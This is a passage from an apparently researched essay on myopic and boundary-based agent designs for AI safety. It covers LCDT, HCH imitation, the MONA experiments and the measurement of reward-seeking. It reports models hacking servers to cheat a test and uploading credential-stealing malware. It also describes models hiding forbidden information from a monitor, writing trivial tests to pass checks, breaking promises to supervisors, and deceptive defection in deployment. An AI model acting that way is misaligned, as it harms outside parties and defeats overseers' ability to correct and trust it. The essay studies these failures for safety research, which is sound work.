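- never make a sacrifice like pressing DEFERENCE;
- never turn itself into an agent without these properties, or create one.

CDT meets most of these conditions but fails the last, because a CDT agent does worse on many decision problems, which gives it a reason to change its decision theory. A commenter objected that the condition about uncertainty is also too weak, since an agent can be certain that it is in a simulation. The agent would need the much more specific belief that it is on an original planet and that no intelligence arranged for its makers to exist. The commenter doubted that anyone could control an AI's beliefs so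 precisely.

Myopia also doesn't determine an agent's goal. An agent can myopically pursue the goal of not pressing the button, and every sequence of actions fits some myopic utility function. Xu and Hubinger think training is unlikely to produce such a goal, but they accept that knowing an agent is myopic is never enough to show that it is safe.

### An agent that assumes it cannot influence anyone

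Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, propose "lonely" causal decision theory (LCDT), which would rule out deception more directly. An LCDT agent has a causal model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, in which some points are marked as agents' decisions. Before choosing, it cuts the last arrow on every path from its current decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions. It replaces the missing influence with a prior, a fixed guess about what it will do. In its model, other agents respond to this guess instead of its actual choice.

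Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each of ten rounds in which it picks the same action as a human, and 100 if they match in an eleventh. If the agent fails to match in all ten rounds, the human will copy it in the eleventh. Otherwise the human will pick one of two actions at random. Matching in all ten rounds gives an expected reward of 10 + 50 = 60, while failing in all ten gives 100. A CDT agent therefore fails on purpose. An LCDT agent assumes that nothing it does can affect the human's choice in the eleventh round, so it has no reason to fail and matches in all ten.

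In another test problem, the agent does not know whether it is in training, where defecting is worth 1 and ends the run, or in deployment, where defecting is worth 4. A deceptive agent would cooperate until it was probably in deployment. The LCDT agent believes that its actions in training cannot affect the overseer, so only deployment matters to its choice and it always defects. Shimi and Hubinger want this result because it lets developers see the defection in training. Hubinger explained in the comments that LCDT is meant to ensure that an agent misbehaves in deployment only if it also misbehaves in training, where its developers can correct it, and is not meant to make the agent aligned.

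LCDT severely limits what an agent can do. An LCDT agent would not ask a person to open a door, because it expects the request to have no effect. If a person supplies its reward, it regards every action as equally good. A commenter noted that the agent could do much better if a sensor supplied the reward, and that it would then have less incentive to manipulate bystanders.

An LCDT agent's ability to plan depends on its prior about its own future actions. If it assumes that it will do nothing after the present step, it never begins a plan with several steps, and it may not even gather information. If it assumes that it will keep choosing much as it does now, it can start building a paperclip factory and expect its later self to continue, provided that turning the factory's work into paperclips doesn't depend on another agent. LCDT therefore allows long-term plans but rules out those that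 work by influencing agents.

Joe Collman, another commenter, argued that the cuts make the agent's beliefs contradictory. Suppose the agent can burn a kite that it expects a person to keep flying. Burning the kite can't change that expectation, because the agent believes it has no influence over the person's decisions. It then has to believe both that the kite is gone and that the person is probably still flying it. Hubinger accepted this, saying that the agent learns about the world with an intact model and that the contradictions appear only when it decides. Collman replied that the agent might still do any amount of harm to people for a tiny gain elsewhere.

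Hubinger mainly wanted to use LCDT for an agent that imitates HCH, a task that does not require influencing anyone. Collman objected that an accurate simulation of HCH would contain parts that behave like agents. The LCDT agent would believe it could not influence those parts, so it would misjudge the effect of any change it made to its simulation. Hubinger called this "a real concern". He hoped the agent could simulate HCH without creating agents inside itself, but admitted there might be no efficient way to do so. Months later, Collman still thought that LCDT removes the incentives it is meant to remove but is "too broken to do anything useful". Hubinger did not expect the final solution to look much like LCDT, because specifying what counts as an agent adds too much complexity.

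That specification is also a weak point for safety. If the model represents a human as a set of mechanisms, none marked as an agent, there is nothing to cut and the agent is free to deceive that person. One commenter imagined such an agent reasoning that it could never influence an agent, but that it had found some inputs to biological neural networks that produce useful results.

### When the agent learns that it is part of the world

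An agent that values only its actions also needs a stable idea of which events are its actions. But every real agent is part of its world, like Emmy in Demski and Garrabrant's example, and a capable one will presumably learn this. Xu and Hubinger do not expect this to destroy its abilities, because people kept acting after they learned that they are made of atoms.

An agent that values its decision rule and ignores consequences may still be unsafe. If it comes to think of itself as the whole universe, its decision rule includes everything that happens, so valuing the rule becomes the same as valuing states of the environment. It might also start to regard "become a different type of agent" as an available action, and so lose the properties that made it safe.

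Hubinger, again as evhub, answers that the boundary has to be robust, meaning that the agent keeps essentially the same concept of its actions and observations whatever else it learns about the world. A cleaning robot might learn that its command to sweep is a voltage in a wire, and that it could produce the same voltage with a battery. With a robust boundary, it would still count only the command as its action. Hubinger thinks such a boundary is not very hard to specify, because a powerful agent will need a good model of the world at several levels of detail anyway. But such a model does not determine which level the agent's values refer to. He also lists problems that a robust boundary would not solve, including superrationality and the creation of other agents that are not myopic.

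A commenter on Xu and Hubinger's post argued that boundaries are real, citing work by Andrew Critch. In Critch's account, a living system has a boundary that approximately separates its inside from the rest of the world. Some features of the boundary carry influence outward and others carry it inward, and the boundary and the inside together make decisions that maintain this arrangement. Examples include cell membranes, fences and national borders. If Critch is right, an agent that studies physics will find something in the world that matches its concept of a boundary. However, the separation is only approximate, and an agent could recognize its boundary and still decide to change it, as people do when they move fences.

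*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes another kind of boundary, which engineers have built between the model and the runtime in language-model agents. Developers can record everything that crosses this boundary, limit which tools the model may use and run its code in isolation. But small changes in the interface's format can change the model's behavior considerably, and the reasons the model writes down may not be the ones that produced its output. Even a system without the power to act can get around its limits by persuading its users. The boundary lets overseers check and block actions, but it does not make the model value its outputs over their effects.

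### The harm of ignoring consequences

Two incidents in 2026 gave reason to worry about agents that care too little about consequences. OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test exploited an unknown software flaw to get wider network access, then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. In a test at Anthropic, the model Claude uploaded a malicious package to the real Python package index, a public library of software. The package ran on outside systems and stole credentials, which Claude used to get further into one organization's infrastructure. Claude had reasoned beforehand that this would be a real attack if the environment was real. It concluded that it was in a simulation, and then took signs of real systems to be part of the simulation.

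One explanation is that Claude knew the possible consequences but gave them too little weight when it chose. Training examples usually end when the task does, before anyone investigates, withdraws access or deals with the damage. On this view, developers should extend the examples to cover what happens next and train models to forecast it. This might help when a model pursues a task carelessly, but a deceptive model could use better forecasts to avoid detection, and a model that foresees harm may still not care about it.

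Other researchers think the OpenAI models were probably seeking a high score on their current task, with no long-term plan. They consider this less dangerous than scheming, since such a model has less reason to sabotage later safety work. But they still expect a sufficiently capable model to find that taking control from humans is the surest way to get a high score. Xu and Hubinger gave the same warning about short-sighted agents.

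Such models are not strictly consequence-blind, because they choose actions for the score that will result. HCH-bot would refuse to upload the package if HCH would, and HCH might well refuse because of the harm to outsiders. All of the bot's caution has to come from HCH, so if its model of HCH misses a danger, nothing else in its objective gives it a reason to stop.

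## Whether such an agent could be capable, and whether training could produce it

An agent like HCH-bot is of little use unless it can do difficult work with lasting effects. In November 2021, Hubinger and several critics argued about whether it could in the comments on his post about how alignment might succeed with current machine learning methods. His plan starts by finding a simple, natural class of agents that can do everything people want from advanced AI but never have a reason to deceive. Developers would then learn to recognize members of this class, steer a model into it early in training and keep it there. Hubinger proposed agents whose objective concerns only their own action across a Cartesian boundary as candidates for the class. He guessed that recognizing members of the class would be the hardest step. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the real difficulty was finding such a class,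 and compared the other steps to plans for what to do after belling the cat.

### The 2021 exchange

Yudkowsky's test case was the design of a nanosystem, a molecular-scale machine with useful effects over hours and days. He argued that such work is far-sighted however a system produces it, just as a computer's plans can be far-sighted even though its transistors contain no models of the future. Hubinger answered that his agent would use all its abilities to find the action closest to what HCH would do. It might reason at length about distant consequences, because HCH's answer depends on them, but it wouldn't choose its action to bring them about. Similarly, someone who bets on a grandmaster's next move has to work out which moves win but need not care who wins.

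The commenter TekhneMakre read Yudkowsky as proposing a conservation law, that if an AI's plans succeed in causing specific distant effects, the AI must have reasoned about those effects. Yudkowsky endorsed this. Hubinger also agreed, but said it didn't count against his proposal. TekhneMakre then argued that an agent that reasons about distant consequences will by default come to value some of them, and that an agent that values them will almost certainly deceive. Hubinger accepted that reasoning about consequences leads to valuing them "by default but not by necessity". TekhneMakre replied that an agent that tries only to imitate someone is barely a consistent idea, because to imitate well it has to organize its own thinking strategically, and that already means trying to do something else.

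Another commenter, dxu, argued on Yudkowsky's behalf that a crude imitator of HCH would lack the planning that makes HCH useful, and an accurate one would also copy its dangers. dxu thought deception and useful planning come from the same kind of reasoning, so a filter that removed only the deception would be as complex as the whole alignment problem. Hubinger proposed imitating something that doesn't deceive. He thought HCH was probably safe, but conceded it was probably not capable enough for a task like the nanosystem. A stronger target might be the hypothesis that scores best when HCH's prior judgment of it is multiplied by how well it predicts the data.

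John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued more generally that an AI imitating people who work on alignment is at least as likely as they are to solve the problem, and may have more time. The argument weakens if the AI imitates HCH instead of people working in their normal way, or if training doesn't produce a faithful imitator. Yudkowsky mainly worried about the quality of the copies. He expected imperfect imitations of a person to become lethal when scaled up to do vast amounts of work, and he expected somebody to build a general AI by an easier route long before anyone could make good enough copies. Hubinger agreed that this defeats a plan based on imitation training alone, since a model can behave like a person in training while pursuing some other goal.

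Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, asked why training a model to imitate HCH wouldn't give it HCH's long-term goals, since the model has to plan for the long term anyway. Hubinger said imitation training alone would probably produce the wrong goal, which is why his plan has further steps. He also considered myopia a more natural target than obedience, because engineers already know how to build weak myopic optimizers but don't know how to build an optimizer that obeys humans, even a weak one. He added that with LCDT, specifying myopia is no more complex than specifying what an agent is.

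Both sides therefore accepted that a capable agent has to understand long-term consequences. They disagreed about how natural it is for such an agent to value only its own action, and so about how hard it would be to produce one that does. Hubinger is right that understanding a consequence does not logically require wanting it, but his critics were mostly arguing about what is likely, and neither side had much evidence about what training favors.

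### What a capable agent has to know

Richens and colleagues have since proved something close to TekhneMakre's conservation law. Their environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent receives goals with up to n parts, such as reaching one state and then another. Its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one given state to another, then the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ with

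|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ), for n greater than 1.

The estimate comes from repeatedly offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Each choice shows which goal the agent is more likely to achieve, and together the choices are used to estimate P. If P is 0.5 and the agent is optimal for goals with up to 51 parts, the error is at most 0.1. An agent with only half the best possible chance of success would need to handle goals with up to 101 parts to guarantee the same accuracy.

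When n is 1, the formula puts no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues prove that this reflects a real property of myopic agents, whose goals concern only the state right after their first action. Even an optimal policy for such goals gives no information about the transition probabilities, so these agents don't need to learn a world model.

HCH-bot may still need a world model, because Richens and colleagues use "myopic" to describe an agent's tasks, whereas Hubinger uses it to describe what an agent values. Their main theorem assumes only that the agent is competent, so it also covers an imitator of HCH that reliably completes long tasks in an environment it can fully observe. The theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a world model, but not what the agent uses the model for. It therefore supports the point on which Hubinger and his critics already agreed, but does not bear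 on their disagreement.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, makes a later version of the critics' case in the 2026 post *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. Byrnes thinks an AI that could found companies or invent new sciences would have only two practical ways to find the right actions. It could search for actions that would achieve its goals for the future, or it could imitate skilled humans. He expects an AI that searches this way to be ruthless by default, turning "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". He thinks language models aren't ruthless because they get nearly all their abilities from imitation, but he argues that imitation can't take an AI far beyond its human training data.

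To illustrate this, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To develop new sciences, they would need a mechanism for deciding which new ideas to keep. He argues that this mechanism would have to select ideas by their consequences, or errors would pile up, and that over the centuries it would replace what the models had learned from people. A commenter objected that people in the box would invent new sciences, so models that failed to do so would be poor imitators of people. The commenter suggested that an AI might instead imitate human inventiveness along with human social instincts. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate a person before or after a month of study, but can't imitate the process of learning in a way that carries over to unfamiliar subjects. The commenter also noted that reinforcement learning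 makes up a growing share of language model training, which weakens the claim that nearly everything comes from imitation.

HCH-bot doesn't fit neatly into either of Byrnes's categories. It imitates HCH, but nobody can run HCH to collect example answers, so the bot has to work out what HCH would answer. On questions beyond present human knowledge, working that out would take a powerful search. Byrnes gives reasons to expect such a search to aim at results in the world, but he does not show that it couldn't aim at matching HCH.

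### Why behavior rarely reveals what an agent values

Even if training produced an agent that behaved well, its developers would have trouble telling what it valued. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* illustrates this with Alice, who cares about the state of the world and refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality. An observation-based Alice would also refuse if she intensely disliked the observation of entering the simulation. An internal-based Alice would refuse mind-altering drugs if she hated being in the state of having decided to take them. Alice would also die to save someone she loves, which fits an agent that places enormous value on the act of rescue whenever it believes that person is in danger. Her behavior rules out only an agent whose utility function depends on actions alone, because that agent would always take its favorite action, and Alice does different things at different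 times.

Xu and Hubinger suggest choosing the simplest description. The environment-based account of Alice is the simplest because the others need a large penalty or bonus for each awkward case. But simplicity doesn't always decide between descriptions. A thermostat responds only to the temperature right around its sensor, so it is hard to describe as valuing the environment. It can be described as valuing either a certain reading or a certain internal state, and these descriptions are equally simple because each reading corresponds to exactly one internal state.

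An agent's ignorance can also hide its type. A cleaning robot that values a clean room and one that values a clean-looking camera image will both sweep, as long as neither has thought of taping a photograph of a clean room over the lens. Overseers watching them during that period cannot tell which one will later cheat.

Xu and Hubinger give one example of inferring something about an agent's type from its behavior. The environment is a single switch, and the agent can either flip it or do nothing. If an optimal agent flips the switch at every step, they infer that it isn't purely environment-based, since an agent that preferred one position would leave the switch there. A commenter objected that an agent with a constant utility function is indifferent between the two positions, so every policy is optimal for it, including endless flipping. Observing one optimal policy is therefore not enough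 to rule out types, though knowing all of the agent's optimal policies could be.

Xu and Hubinger had set ties aside as having probability zero. A reply to the objection stated a similar assumption explicitly, saying that the inference works if no two histories have the same utility. The reply conceded that this assumption is plausible for a complex utility function over observations or actions but probably not for a simple one over states of the world. That is a serious weakness, because the example is meant to rule out utility functions over states of the world. A paperclip maximizer, for instance, would be indifferent to a switch that had no effect on paperclips.

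### Training for a type

Reward alone therefore cannot determine which type of agent training produces. Suppose developers reward an agent for following a decision rule whose actions win high approval. The same rewards also fit an agent that tries to create situations in which its actions win high approval. Which agent they get depends on the training process's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to find some solutions rather than others that score equally well. Xu and Hubinger expect much of this bias to come from stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network in small steps. They call for research on how it affects structural agents.

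They also suggest rewarding the agent for its internal workings, such as valuing actions, reasoning about decision rules or lacking certain kinds of uncertainty. This would require transparency tools that can find an objective inside a network, and a better account of what a structural agent would look like there.

Hubinger's 2021 plan needs similar tools to recognize the right class of agents. The tools would only have to work on models that are not yet deceptive, which makes the task easier. But the plan has each model use the tools to help train a more capable version of itself. One reader asked how anyone could rule out that the new version was already deceptive, in which case the tools might not work on it.

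### Myopic training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar and colleagues tested a more modest approach in *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to earn more reward over a whole task, so it can teach the agent to use early steps to set up a later cheat. Under MONA, an overseer scores each action by how useful they expect it to be for the rest of the task, and training optimizes the action only for its immediate reward plus this approval score. Training therefore gives the agent no incentive to influence later rewards, though the agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present action.

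In one experiment, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. The tests earned reward for being valid and correct, not for being thorough. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very easy tests, then poor code that passed them. Models trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

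Another experiment used invented loan applications. The applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the direction of their cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The agent had to rewrite each application without the nationality and then decide from the rewrite, and a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrite. For example, it called a Welsh teacher's debt-to-income ratio "very low", but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had very little disposable income. When the experimenters changed the nationality labels, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply but the MONA agent's did not. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

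The source of the approval mattered a great deal. In one variant, a fixed copy of the decision-maker finished each task, and the result was used as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to hide the nationality in the summary's tone, even though training was still myopic. The overseer therefore has to judge whether a plan looks good without seeing how it turns out.

These results partly support Hubinger on capability, since they show that optimizing one step at a time can produce useful behavior over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that perfect approval would lead to an optimal policy. But the foresight comes from the overseer, so training doesn't reward the agent for learning a plan whose merits the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert Go players until after the game.

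Myopic training also does not guarantee myopic reasoning. Language models learn by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a MONA agent could still cheat over several steps, for example because of a character it acquired in other training. Their experiments show that changing the training incentive can change behavior, but not whether the resulting agent values only the present step.

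### Measuring what a model tries to please

Researchers can also learn more about a model's objective by changing what it believes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning makes models seek the approval of their grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that prefers single quotation marks in code and company leaders who prefer double ones, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model that serves its developers should follow the leaders' preference in both cases, while a reward-seeking model should follow the grader's.

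The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or company leaders. It identified the right target in most cases, but the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader in three of four evaluations. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader. How the versions handled conflicts between other parties, such as users and company leaders, changed little.

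In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who prefer honesty, the late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time. When these preferences were reversed, it did so 9% of the time. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%. Training a model to cheat also made it favor the grader's preferences more. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version that had learned to cheat on programming tests shifted by 86 points.

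Changing a model's beliefs reveals more than watching it in one situation, because agents that behave alike under one set of beliefs can behave differently under another. But the method does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect another goal, for example by avoiding modification. Hubinger's worry about deceptive alignment is about the second kind of model. Højmark and colleagues note that their evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run, mostly on short tasks, and that the added documents could have changed the models in unintended ways.

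In theory, the broad training that a capable agent would probably need should also favor reward-seeking, because working out what the grader will reward helps on nearly every task, while a trick suited to one task helps only there. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very unlikely. Højmark and colleagues likewise expect models to become more likely to discover this strategy and rely on it as reinforcement learning continues. If they are right, the inductive bias that Xu and Hubinger's agents depend on may make training less likely to produce them.
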